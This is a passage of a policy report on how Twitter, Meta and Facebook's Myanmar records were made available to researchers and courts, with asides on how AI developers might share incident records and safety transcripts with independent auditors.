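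The researchers identified 169 of the suspected accounts as likely replacements for particular removed accounts by comparing usernames, profile descriptions and contacts. They needed the unhashed files because similar usernames, such as "ahmet_01" and "ahmet_02", have completely different hashes. Some users had prepared for removal by naming a backup account in their profile. In January 2020, the one month when both groups were active, the removed accounts interacted with the new ones 530 times, mostly by retweeting them. By December 2021, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the suspected accounts, or 31 per cent.

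This is good evidence that the operation survived, but it doesn't show the operation's size. Only 40 of the new accounts appear in the January contacts. Twitter also suspends accounts for spam, hacking and abuse, so a suspension does not prove a link to the party. Merhi and colleagues trained a language model to tell state-linked accounts from ordinary ones, and it labelled 79 per cent of the suspended accounts as state-linked. Their published precision implies that it also gave that label to about 900 of 3,000 ordinary Turkish-speaking users. Twitter had warned in 2019 against looking for accounts that resemble those in the archive, because the method catches real people who happen to share a political view.

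The study also exposed a gap in the tiered system. The licence governed Twitter's files but did not protect people whom researchers came to suspect by using those files. Merhi and colleagues kept the smaller removed accounts anonymous, as the archive's public version did. But they posted the IDs of all the accounts they suspected on a public website, including more than 1,200 that their own model had classified as ordinary users.

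### Twitter chose the cases and kept the evidence

Twitter published an operation only if it could reliably tie the accounts to a state. It said it used public and proprietary signals and worked with governments, police and other companies. It published its conclusions without the login records or other technical evidence behind them. Releasing that evidence could have helped operators avoid detection, but without it outsiders could not repeat the attribution. *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) acknowledges that it was unclear how many accounts Twitter had missed or wrongly included, and assumes that both numbers were small.

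Twitter corrected at least one error in the archive, reassigning to Venezuela 228 accounts that it had wrongly linked to Russia in the first release. These made up about 6 per cent of the Russian file. According to François and douek, Twitter's head of site integrity credited an independent researcher with spotting the inconsistency. The researcher could do so because Twitter had published the posts and not just the number of accounts.

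Omissions were harder to spot. François and douek note that Facebook disclosed a campaign linked to Turning Point USA, an American conservative group, but Twitter's archive left it out because no state was involved. The archive also lacked a Russia-linked operation called NAEBC, even though Twitter had acted against it. Researchers got every tweet from a network that moderators removed as an influence operation, but if moderators removed the same network as spam, it was only counted in a half-yearly total. François and douek argue that this gave companies a reason to choose the label based on the publicity they wanted. They also point out that nobody outside the companies knew how many campaigns existed. A year with more disclosures could mean more propaganda, better detection or a broader definition of an influence operation.

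Twitter also withheld some accounts from the operations it disclosed. When it removed a Saudi network of more than 88,000 accounts, it released only the core and a random sample of the rest, to protect hacked users and because researchers had asked it to filter out unrelated spam. For a Chinese network in 2020, it released the 23,750 core accounts but none of the roughly 150,000 that had amplified them, according to ITPro's *Twitter discloses removal of state-linked information operations*. The Saudi release was better for research because a random sample shows what the missing accounts were like, whereas the Chinese files contain only the core, about 14 per cent of the network.

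The archive also lacked ordinary users for comparison. Wang and colleagues mapped the retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts that Twitter had linked to different states. They reported deliberate cooperation among 13 states, and their main examples were Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. But they assumed that any contact between two listed accounts was coordinated. Such contacts were rare, at about 0.14 per cent of the Cuban accounts' tweets, and people who argue about politics online often retweet strangers abroad.

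Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the analysis with a control group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They scored each account's contact with another state's accounts as

score = (s / S) × (s / P)

where s is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to them, S is the total number of its retweets or replies, and P is the number of posts they wrote. Suppose an account sent 5 of its 50 retweets to a group that had written 100 posts. Its score is 5/50 × 5/100 = 0.005. If the group had written 10,000 posts, the score would be a hundred times smaller, because the account had far more chances to come across one.

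Researchers tested whether accounts in the archive scored higher than a control group of ordinary users on several signs of coordination, including sharing identical links and retweeting within ten seconds. None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. Contact between the Egyptian-Emirati and Qatari accounts had looked suspicious on a map of the whole network, but a comparison with ordinary users gave a p-value of 0.49 for the difference in retweets. This means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about half the time.

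This weakens the claim of cooperation among 13 states but does not disprove it. Pantè and colleagues had no control data for six of the 13, including Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Choosing good controls is also difficult. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) describes controls chosen because they used the same hashtags as the removed accounts, and warns that this favours very active users and may let in spammers or other coordinated groups. Twitter could have drawn a proper random sample from its own records, but outside researchers had to rely on workarounds like this one.

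### The Moderation Research Consortium

In early 2022 Twitter stopped adding to the public archive and began sharing new data only with approved researchers, through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. Silicon Republic's *Twitter opens content moderation consortium to researchers globally* reports that the consortium's pilot shared data from about 15 operations with partners including the Stanford Internet Observatory, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan fact-checking group. Twitter opened applications to everyone else that September.

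Applicants had to work mainly for a university, news organisation, nonprofit or civil society research group, or be studying for a master's degree or doctorate. X's rules also required experience in data analysis, a specific non-commercial project and a plan for keeping the data secure. They excluded government and industry employees, and anyone who planned to pass the data to a government. DSA Observatory's *Twitter Alludes to Implementing Article 40, DSA (Data Access & Scrutiny)* pointed out that the consortium was more open than the research access EU law was about to require, because it accepted journalists and had no restriction by country. Twitter did not review members' findings, and it made no promise about the quality of the data or how often it would arrive.

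Members got the unhashed archive back to 2018 and some new operations. One, from the summer of 2022, consisted of accounts promoting pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. Lawfare contributors describe it as the first dataset they had seen in which Twitter named the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin. This counts against the suspicion that Twitter exposed only America's rivals. Still, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed the accounts, note that Twitter and Meta had provided data on only part of the activity.

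Elon Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022. According to former employees cited in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (Dang, 2023), the consortium had by then accepted about 50 researchers and was preparing at least a dozen new datasets. Nearly all of the 10 to 15 people who worked on the consortium then left the company. Twitter never announced a closure. The Stanford group stopped hearing from Twitter in mid-November and no longer had a contact there. In January 2023 members could still open the older files but had received nothing new for at least two months.

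*Visual Identities in Troll Farms* (Bastos, 2025), a study of the fake accounts' profile pictures, reports that the final dataset covers 115,474 accounts and 57 operations. Only 40,407 of those accounts had profile details and a picture that could still be downloaded while the consortium gave access. In September 2025, X still offered the hashed public files to anyone who entered an email address and accepted its developer terms, and the same page still invited applications to the consortium. The public files stop at early 2022, so they contain nothing from the full-scale war in Ukraine or the war in Gaza. Repeating the Turkish study would now be much harder because it relied on the free interface that Twitter closed in 2023.

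### Tiered release for AI incident records

An AI developer could release its user incident records in a similar way. A public file might list each incident's date, type of misuse, model version and outcome, with a hash for the account so that readers could see repeat offenders. Approved researchers could read the conversations under a licence. The developer would have to hide more than Twitter did, because most accounts in Twitter's archive were fake, whereas chatbot users are usually real people who often describe their own lives. The developer should leave the conversations out of the public file and compute the hashes with a secret key. Without the key, anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for matches.

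Even a complete file of this kind would contain only the misuse that the developer caught. If it lists 400 attempts to write malware in a month, there may have been 420 attempts or 40,000, and the file would look the same. To find out, an auditor would need to see conversations that the developer's filters had passed, including any that staff had closed under a milder label. As with regrading transcripts, a clean sample does not rule out many misses. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations out of 10 million and finds no malware attempts, the developer could still have missed up to about 10,000, which would mean it caught fewer than 4 per cent. An easier check is to send the system a few hundred disguised requests and count how many it flags, though this measures detection only of the tricks that the auditor has thought of.

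## Analysis inside a company-controlled environment in the Meta Content Library

Researchers could keep the files from Twitter's archive, but with the Meta Content Library they work on Meta's data remotely and usually take away only their results. The library covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Approved users can search posts on a website without programming. For larger analyses, they use an API that works only inside a clean room. The main exception began in 2024, when Meta started letting researchers download posts by widely known people and organisations from the website, according to a letter the company sent to US senators.

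### Applying for access

Researchers originally applied to the Social Media Archive (SOMAR), part of ICPSR, a large social science data archive at the University of Michigan. To use the API, they needed approval from an ethics board, signatures from their institution and evidence of technical skills, according to CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). Some applications were stuck for a month or more. One researcher told Mimizuka and colleagues that the legal agreement between the university and Meta probably took "several weeks, maybe a few months".

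Applications moved to Meta's own portal on 8 December 2025 (SOMAR, 2026). CASD, a French centre for secure data access, now checks whether each applicant and project qualifies. According to Meta's *Get access*, this check takes two to three weeks, and Meta usually needs another two to three weeks to process the application. CASD reviews applications independently, but Meta makes the final decision. In its *Research Tools Terms and Conditions*, Meta (2025) reserves the right to authorise research "in its sole discretion".

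### Two clean rooms

The lead researcher chooses one of two clean rooms for the whole team. The first was SOMAR's Virtual Data Enclave. Users logged in to a virtual Windows computer, connected from there to a virtual Linux computer, and opened a notebook (a document that combines code, notes and results) to query Meta's servers. *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments* (Bruns and Vodden, 2026) describes this arrangement as cumbersome, and exceptionally slow from outside the United States.

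Meta's own Secure Research Environment grew out of a platform that Meta had introduced for other data (Meta, 2022). Users start a notebook in a protected browser window. Bruns and Vodden consider the environment a vast improvement in usability. The table compares it with ICPSR's Virtual Data Enclave, based mainly on Meta's *Secure computing platforms* and ICPSR's *SOMAR Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)*.

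| | Michigan's Virtual Data Enclave | Meta's Secure Research Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | SOMAR | Meta |
| Price | $1,000 for setup, then $371 a month | Free |
| Software | Python, R, Stata; MAXQDA on request | Python, R, Stata |
| AI models | On request, after a security review | Approved models from Hugging Face, a public model library |
| Output check | By ICPSR staff | Automatic |
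| Export of raw data | No | No |
| Deletion | Every 180 days, researchers delete posts that have left the library | Every month, Meta deletes all query results and most files |

SOMAR introduced fees in 2026 to pay for computing, storage, security and staff. A new team pays $5,452 in its first year, which pushes researchers with little money towards Meta's own clean room. SOMAR's clean room at the University of Michigan offers only limited independence from Meta, because Meta still approves every user and supplies the data through its API.

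A researcher can retrieve up to 500,000 records from the library in any seven days. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) used more than 37 million Facebook posts collected through CrowdTangle. At the library's limit, one person would need 74 weeks to retrieve that many.

### What researchers can take out and publish

In the Michigan clean room, ICPSR staff review everything a researcher wants to take out, and can approve code, charts, tables and summary statistics. Manual checks like these are a major bottleneck at secure research facilities, according to *SACRO*, a project by British universities and health bodies to automate part of the checking.

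Meta's *Export Jupyter notebooks* explains that the software automatically keeps a notebook's code, notes and images but removes all other results. It filters results by format, regardless of how much they reveal. Going by this description, it would remove a table of ten national averages but let through an hourly chart of one person's posts. Meta's terms restrict the publication of personal data, but researchers have to apply that rule themselves. Meta planned to add a fuller review in early 2026.

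Researchers can publish without showing Meta their manuscript if the paper uses only library data. They should cite the library and tell Meta when the paper appears. Meta has stricter rules for some of its other research data and must review those results before publication, according to its *Policy guide*.

### What monthly deletion does to a study

On the first of each month, Meta closes its environment for 24 hours and deletes all query results, along with every file that isn't a notebook. Code, notes and graphics in the notebooks are kept. According to Meta's *Data deletion*, the purpose is to carry users' decisions to delete or hide posts over to researchers' copies. Meta advises researchers to rerun their queries each month and warns that the new results will not exactly match the old ones.

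Suppose that in May a researcher searches for posts about a militia and gets 10,000 results. In June, the same search for the same dates returns 8,200. The researcher still has the chart from May but not the list of posts, so they can't tell which 1,800 disappeared or who wrote them. If the militia has been deleting its own threats, that evidence is lost. A student who spent May labelling posts as incitement in a spreadsheet would lose the labels as well.

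Deletion also limits the size of a dataset. A researcher who retrieves the maximum of 500,000 records every week could gather about 2.5 million in Meta's environment before the next deletion. Comments have a separate weekly limit of the same size. The most discussed post in Bekavac and Mayer's audit of Instagram and TikTok had about 3.2 million comments. A researcher could never have all the comments on a post that popular in Meta's environment at once, unless colleagues pooled their allowances.

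Posts can disappear quickly. Bekavac and Mayer collected the videos that TikTok recommended to a test account before Germany's 2025 election. By 4 March, up to eight weeks later, 23 per cent were no longer available. The share was 46 per cent for political videos and 21 per cent for the others. Only about a tenth of the videos were political, so the figure for them comes from a small sample, and Meta's platforms may differ. But if political posts disappear faster there too, a study that starts over every month will increasingly underestimate them.

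Meta's aim is reasonable, because old copies of deleted posts can endanger the people who wrote them. But its method also deletes posts that are still public. Under the Michigan rule, researchers delete only posts that are no longer in the library, which shows that Meta could accept a narrower requirement. Meta also exempts projects that help identify or understand systemic risks in the European Union. A researcher studying incitement in Ethiopia could therefore keep the data only by connecting the study to a risk in the EU.

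### Who can work this way

Bruns and Vodden argue that clean rooms favour researchers who can program. Much critical work on social media comes from media and communication studies, where fewer researchers can. The library's website helps with simple searches, but it lacks some of what CrowdTangle offered. For example, according to a letter published by CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, CrowdTangle showed at a glance how an account's following had grown, whereas library users would have to program this themselves in Python.

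Clean rooms also suit statistical work better than close reading. Bruns and Vodden point out that researchers usually can't export even a small sample, code it by hand and bring it back. They say that clean rooms lack the standard programs for such work, although ICPSR now offers one, MAXQDA, on request. Researchers can't use commercial language models because the rooms have no access to the open web. They can install smaller open models, but these may be little help with Burmese or Tigrinya.

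The isolation also hampers research across platforms. To trace a faked massacre video from Telegram to Facebook, an analyst would have to study each platform separately and compare the totals. A Canadian project that monitors politicians and news outlets across several platforms lost its Facebook coverage when CrowdTangle closed, because its system could not work with the clean room, according to *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025). Fabio Giglietto, who found that Americans were missing from the URLs dataset, led a team that used CrowdTangle to detect accounts sharing links in a coordinated way and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. He told CJR that the library did not allow such automatic exports.

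Bruns and Vodden expect all this to widen the gap between large, well-funded teams and isolated researchers, and between universities in rich countries and those elsewhere. They offer no figures, but the argument is plausible. Meta's environment is free, so researchers mainly need programmers, lawyers and time, which are easier to find at a large American university than at a small one in Nairobi.

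### Coverage compared with CrowdTangle

Nobody seems to have published a test that ran the same searches in CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library and counted the results. In principle, the library covers more. CrowdTangle included about 6 million Facebook pages and groups, mainly large ones and others that users had asked it to add. *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024), by early testers at the Social Media Lab, a Canadian university lab, reports that the library's search covered all public posts. The library also added comments and view counts. But Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* quotes an advocate for researchers who had heard of searches that used to give hundreds of results and now gave fewer than 50. CJR and its partners found that the library had fewer features on eleven topics, but they did not count posts.

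In the best measurement of the library's coverage, Bekavac and Mayer recorded the posts that Instagram recommended to a test account during the 2024 US election campaign, and could find only about half of them in the library. About the same share of the posts came from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, Meta's minimum for including personal accounts at the time. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 that November and to 100 a year later, according to its changelog. A minimum of 100 would exclude only 2.5 per cent of the posts in the test feed. The library's coverage has therefore probably improved a great deal, although deletions and other restrictions still reduce it.

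Even this check was difficult, because the library doesn't accept the web address of an Instagram post. Bekavac and Mayer had to search for each post by author and caption, and look for 79 posts without captions by hand. They also acknowledge that their automated test accounts may have broken Meta's terms, which forbid collecting data outside its official tools. An outside researcher who strictly follows the terms has no practical way to find out what is missing. In its *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, asks for a way to audit the accuracy and completeness of the data that platforms supply.

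### What is missing from a war

The minimum of 100 followers matters more for studying a war than for studying a recommended feed, because the feed favours popular accounts. A teenager who films an air strike may have only 60 followers. New accounts and their posts can also take up to four days to appear in the library. If the teenager opens an account, posts the video and deletes it the next day out of fear, researchers may never find it there.

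The library shows only what is public now, so it leaves out posts that moderators have removed, such as those of the Myanmar officials. It may also leave out age-restricted content, which could include graphic footage of war crimes. For posts that remain, researchers see less than Meta sends to an ordinary user's browser. Bekavac and Mayer compared the data for one Instagram post and found 236 fields in the browser but 100 in the API. Some of the missing fields seemed to record moderators' decisions and limits on sharing, so a researcher could find a general's post without learning whether Meta had restricted its spread.

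Searches cover all languages, but the library excludes some countries. According to Meta, it also leaves out any Instagram post with a location restriction, which can result from local law or legal action. If a government gets Meta to block an Instagram post within its borders, researchers everywhere lose it from the library, even though users in other countries can still see it. A study of state censorship on Instagram would therefore lack the posts it needs to examine. On Facebook, a restricted post is hidden only from researchers or clean rooms in the restricted location.

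### Do past abuses justify the controls?

Meta told the senators that the clean room protects data against unauthorised access and use. Once researchers download a dataset, a platform can no longer control who gets a copy. Bruns and Vodden accept this concern as valid but say that platforms have exaggerated it, and that real harm from data sharing among academics is "exceptionally rare". They do not list known cases, so the claim rests on their judgement as experienced researchers who would benefit from looser rules.

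In the most famous abuse, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data from users of a quiz app and their Facebook friends and passed it to Cambridge Analytica. A clean room would have prevented that transfer, but his app collected private information through an interface for software developers, whereas the library contains public posts. The Turkish study of Twitter's archive is a closer comparison, because an output check might have stopped Merhi and colleagues from publishing the IDs of accounts they merely suspected. It would not have stopped the Twitter employee who informed on Saudi dissidents, because he already worked for the company.

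These cases support vetting researchers, preventing bulk downloads and checking results for names. They don't explain why Meta's software removes harmless tables, or why Meta deletes posts that are still public. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, argue that platforms undermine their privacy argument by giving business partners extensive access. This comparison is weaker in Meta's case, because the business tools they mention include one that Meta describes as helping advertisers analyse their own advertising, which is different from searching everyone's public posts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) alleges more directly that Facebook restricted researchers' data on privacy grounds while giving private companies less restricted data for free.

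Meta also had a reputation to protect. In 2020, a New York Times reporter used CrowdTangle to run an automated Twitter account that listed each day's most popular link posts by US Facebook pages. Right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. Giglietto, who had helped to set it up, said the library would not allow anything similar. Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave a misleading picture because it couldn't measure how many people saw a post. That criticism was fair, but Meta could have addressed it by adding view counts to a tool that journalists could still use.

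### A clean room for safety data

An AI developer could let auditors read material too dangerous to release in a clean room. A biologist could examine 300 test questions about pathogens, along with the model's full answers, and leave with only a table of grades. Unlike adding noise, this would leave the text intact. ICPSR bans screenshots, but no software can stop someone from photographing a screen or memorising a recipe, so the developer would still have to vet auditors and might show them the most dangerous items only in a supervised office.

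If the developer ran the clean room, it could monitor the audit. Meta already counts each researcher's queries to enforce its limits. Its terms don't explicitly mention recording what researchers look at, but whoever runs the servers could record it. A developer that knew which transcripts an auditor had opened could work out which claims were in doubt and prepare a defence, or quietly correct the records.

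Limits on tools and outside data could also weaken an audit. To regrade 5,000 long transcripts, an auditor would probably want help from a strong AI model. The graphics processor in Meta's environment has 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little to run the best open models. To find missing test runs, an auditor would also need to bring in outside records for comparison. According to its FAQ, Meta doesn't allow researchers to upload data for use with the library, and its terms forbid combining library data with other data without permission. Similar rules at an AI developer would block this comparison, which is the most useful check for omissions.

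Finally, the developer could end the audit. Meta can withdraw access "at any time and for any or no reason" and require researchers to delete their data. A developer with the same power could lock out an auditor who had found a serious problem. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period, but the auditor might have to go to court to enforce it. If the audit took place in a university's clean room, the university would need its own complete copy of the data, fixed as of the day the audit began. Otherwise the data would still come from the developer's servers, as Meta's does in Michigan, and the developer could cut it off.

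## Disclosure of Facebook's preserved Myanmar records

The Meta Content Library leaves out posts that moderators have removed, and for Myanmar those posts include important evidence of genocide. In 2018 Facebook took down hundreds of pages and accounts linked to the country's military, but it kept copies. Facebook gave UN investigators about 1.5 million pages of documents. The Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide, spent three years in the US courts trying to get the records, and a judge ruled that it could not have the private messages.

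### What Facebook removed and kept

In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account, with almost 12 million followers between them. In October and December it removed another 425 pages, 17 groups, 135 Facebook accounts and 15 Instagram accounts. The August removals included the accounts of the armed forces' commander-in-chief and the military's television network. But many of the pages had names such as "Beauty and Classic" and "Let's Laugh Casually", and nothing on them showed that the military was behind them. Facebook calls this *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*.

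The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said in December 2021 that Facebook still had the content because it routinely stores what it removes in case a user appeals successfully, and because it expected that an international body might ask for these records. It kept some of them at the request of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council had set up to collect evidence of serious crimes and prepare files for prosecutors. By late 2021 Facebook had sent the IIMM 13 batches of documents and was discussing further requests.

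Copies made in 2018 may not include posts that officials had already deleted. In June 2012, the spokesperson for Myanmar's president wrote on his personal Facebook account that troops would "completely destroy" Rohingya militants and that he did not want to hear about human rights. Violence broke out a week later. The post had disappeared by the time UN investigators quoted it in 2018, so someone must have saved the text beforehand.

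### The Gambia's request in the US courts

The IIMM can gather evidence but cannot hold Myanmar responsible. To do that, The Gambia had sued Myanmar in November 2019 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. It wanted Facebook's records as evidence that Myanmar officials had intended genocide.

Governments usually request evidence from abroad through a legal assistance treaty. Facebook suggested doing this, but The Gambia has no such treaty with the United States, according to Opinio Juris' *The Republic of The Gambia v Facebook, Inc* (2020). A faster procedure under the US CLOUD Act also requires an agreement between the two countries. On 8 June 2020 The Gambia therefore applied to the federal court in Washington under section 1782, a US law that lets judges order people and companies to produce evidence for foreign and international proceedings.

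The Gambia asked for 12 categories of documents and messages linked to Myanmar officials' accounts. It also wanted the files from Facebook's own investigation and sworn testimony from a company representative. Facebook objected that the request was too burdensome and that a privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, prohibited much of the disclosure.

On 22 September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui granted most of the request. Facebook challenged his order before James Boasberg, a more senior judge of the same court. Meanwhile, it agreed to hand over public posts with their metadata. On 3 December, Boasberg ruled that the Act barred Facebook from disclosing the private material.

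| Records requested | Faruqui's order, September 2021 | Position after Boasberg's ruling, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and metadata | Disclose | Facebook had agreed to produce them |
| Private pages and messages | Disclose | The Act prohibits disclosure |
| Files from Facebook's investigation | Disclose, except privileged documents | Scope of the request left open |
| Testimony from the company | Refused as too burdensome | On hold while the two sides negotiated |

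The Gambia asked Boasberg to reconsider, and he refused in March 2022. In January 2023 he approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute over posts and investigation files, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2023). The case closed that August after the two sides agreed to a final judgment (Mealey's, *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar’s Acts Of Genocide*, 2023).

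### Are deleted messages a backup?

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when email was new and existing privacy law did not clearly protect it. The Act prohibits companies that carry messages from voluntarily disclosing their contents, with a few exceptions, such as when a user consents. It has separate rules for other records, such as login addresses.

The ban applies to messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as either temporary storage while a message is in transit or storage "for purposes of backup protection". Nobody argued that the Myanmar messages were still in transit, so the dispute was over whether Facebook's copies were backups.

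Faruqui decided that the preserved records were not backups, because a backup stands in for an original and Facebook had permanently deleted the originals. He also treated some "private" groups as public because their administrators let in anyone who asked and the officials plainly wanted a large audience. Alexa Koenig, who directed the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, called Facebook's backup argument "a stretch" in Just Security's *Q&A on Court Ordering Facebook to Disclose Content on Myanmar Genocide*. But she warned that treating private groups as public could become dangerous if courts did not limit it carefully.

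Boasberg began with dictionary definitions of a backup as a copy or a reserve, neither of which requires the original to survive. He also cited a 1986 congressional report that supported protecting the copies an email provider keeps after a customer deletes a message. He saw no reason why that protection should disappear when the company, rather than the customer, deleted the content.

His most persuasive argument was that if deletion ended the protection, Facebook could close anyone's account and then give that person's messages to whomever it liked. Techdirt's *Bizarre Magistrate Judge Ruling Says That If Facebook Deletes An Account* had criticised Faruqui's order for much the same reason. The danger was real, because governments that want a dissident's messages often accuse the dissident of breaking a platform's rules.

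The dictionary argument is weaker. Facebook told the court that after the removal, the copies stayed on the same servers, in the same place and format. Most people would call that hiding a file, not backing it up. Boasberg acknowledged that no court seemed to have decided the question before, and that courts disagreed even about messages that nobody had deleted.

In its request for reconsideration, The Gambia argued that the Act did not protect these account holders. The Act defines a "user" as a person or entity that the provider has authorised to use the service, and its definition of a "person" mentions US and state officials but not foreign ones. The Gambia concluded that Myanmar's officials were not users, and that people who broke Facebook's rules were not authorised. Boasberg rejected both arguments in *Republic of the Gambia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022). He pointed out that the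 ban on disclosure protects messages held by a certain kind of service and does not mention users.

As a result, a general planning an attack gets the same protection as a dissident hiding from him. Boasberg's reading would also limit what the IIMM could receive, because the ban covers disclosure to "any person or entity" and a UN mandate is not an obvious exception. Congress could add an exception for international courts investigating atrocities, and Koenig said the case put pressure on it to update the law.

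### What the login records showed

*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, published by the IIMM in March 2024, analyses 43 of the 52 pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. Facebook removed six of the 43 over human rights violations and the other 37 for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The investigators studied posts from July to December 2017. This period covers the 55 days before a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts on 25 August, and the military's "clearance operations" afterwards. During those operations, soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya and hundreds of thousands more fled.

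The investigators read the posts and found thousands that met their definition of hate speech. Many presented the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism or to Myanmar's other ethnic groups. They also looked at who had created, administered and edited each page, which IP addresses posts came from, and when the same material appeared on different pages. Pages often shared administrators or editors, and identical posts sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that people regularly posted to the pages from IP addresses that the military also used. The IIMM concluded that the 43 pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military.

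An outsider in 2017 could have noticed the identical posts, but these would have proved little. Pages commonly copy popular material from each other, and an entertainment page might repeat a rumour about the Rohingya just to attract readers. The lists of administrators and the IP addresses tied the pages to the military, and only Facebook had those records. No public interface has ever provided them, and neither does the Meta Content Library.

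A shared administrator is stronger evidence that pages are connected than a shared IP address, which can be a coincidence because mobile networks often route many customers through one address. Several pages that share administrators and IP addresses and publish the same posts within minutes of each other are very unlikely to be independent.

The investigators had to start from the pages that Facebook had chosen to remove. They could show that these pages belonged to one network, but not how many others the military ran or what share of the hatred on Facebook came from the network. Twitter's archive had the same weakness. Outside researchers also cannot repeat the most important part of the analysis without the login records. The analysis is still more credible than a company's own announcement because a separate body with no stake in Facebook's reputation examined the records and reached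 a similar conclusion.

### A study of Myanmar from outside

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) shows how much researchers can learn without such records. From August 2025 to July 2026, the group used keyword searches, the platforms' recommendations and tips from other organisations to collect 612 hateful posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. Of these, 232 were on Facebook, 301 on Telegram and 79 on TikTok. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya.

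The group used the Facebook posts to test the company's moderation. It watched each post for a month without reporting it, and 132 of the 232 disappeared. It then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook deleted three, rejected 89 reports and never answered the other eight. After appeals, 13 more posts came down, leaving 84 online.

The reporting test is the most useful part of the study, because the researchers knew what they had reported and could see how Facebook responded. The 132 earlier disappearances are harder to interpret because Facebook shows the same notice whether a moderator removed a post or its author deleted it. The researchers still credit Facebook's systems with removing a substantial share of the posts, which goes further than their evidence allows. They also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the figures,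 so the figures reveal little about how Facebook handles direct calls for violence.

Human Rights Myanmar had also planned to measure whether the platforms' algorithms spread hateful posts more widely, but gave up after months of monitoring, mainly because the platforms disclosed too little. It also could not see who ran anonymous accounts. The study does not identify a coordinated campaign like the one in 2017, but this is weak evidence that none exists. If the military were running a new network of entertainment pages, Human Rights Myanmar might have collected posts from several of them without realising they were connected.

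The IIMM had access to the pages' login records, but only for a period that had ended more than six years earlier. Human Rights Myanmar published its outside study within months of its last observation. Facebook could act on a study like this while the posts were still spreading, whereas the login records were mainly useful for deciding afterwards who was responsible.

### The World Court's judgment

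The ICJ held hearings from 12 to 29 January 2026 and examined witnesses called by both countries, according to the IIMM's page *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, reports that The Gambia drew on the IIMM's work to argue that the military had deliberately spread hatred of the Rohingya on social media. Its lawyers spent much of 13 January on fake accounts and the hundreds of military operatives who they said ran them, Hunt (2026) reports in *International Court*. They also used material that was once public, including a Facebook video from August 2017 in which a soldier promised to clear "the villages where those animals live", as Johnson (2026) describes in *Myanmar’s Rohingya People Called ‘Muslim Dogs’ Before Attacks, ICJ Hears*.

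On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment. AFP reported in *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) that the court had never before found that a state committed genocide. Myanmar cannot appeal the ruling.

The Facebook evidence played a part in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), which has a section on the weight of the IIMM's reports and another on what the judges call the "Facebook military network". The judges found that the military had "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network, in a sentence that Staschen (2026) quoted on Mastodon. They considered hate speech as one of several factors relevant to genocidal intent, alongside the killings, sexual violence,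 burning of villages and scale of the operations. But they decided by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

The contribution of The Gambia's own case against Facebook is less clear. Facebook's data can be traced to the courtroom most clearly through the IIMM's analysis, which didn't depend on The Gambia winning that case. The private messages might have mattered most on the question that divided the judges. The six dissenters agreed that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them. Messages between commanders might have supported either side.

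### Would the Act cover chatbot conversations?

The same law might apply to an AI developer that wanted to show user incident records to an auditor. The Act covers two kinds of service, and a chatbot is not clearly either one.

An *electronic communication service* lets its users send and receive messages, as Facebook does. A chatbot with a group chat would probably count as one when it carries messages between its users. When someone types a question to the chatbot itself, a court might treat the developer as the recipient, much as a shop is the recipient of a customer's email. The Act allows disclosure with a recipient's consent, so the developer could then share the conversation under the Act.

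A *remote computing service* offers the public computer storage or processing, which sounds more like a chatbot. But the Act protects the contents only if the provider holds them solely to provide that service and is not allowed to access them for any other purpose. A developer that is allowed to train its models on users' conversations would probably fail this condition, while one that processes a hospital's records under a contract forbidding any other use would be more likely to meet it.

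The Act therefore seems less of an obstacle for ordinary chatbot conversations than it was for Facebook's private messages, though a court could disagree. Other privacy laws and the developer's promises to users could still prevent disclosure. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by asking users in advance to let a named audit body read conversations that the developer flags for misuse. The developer's own test transcripts don't raise this problem, because its staff or software, not outside users, wrote the prompts.

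### Keeping safety records for a later audit

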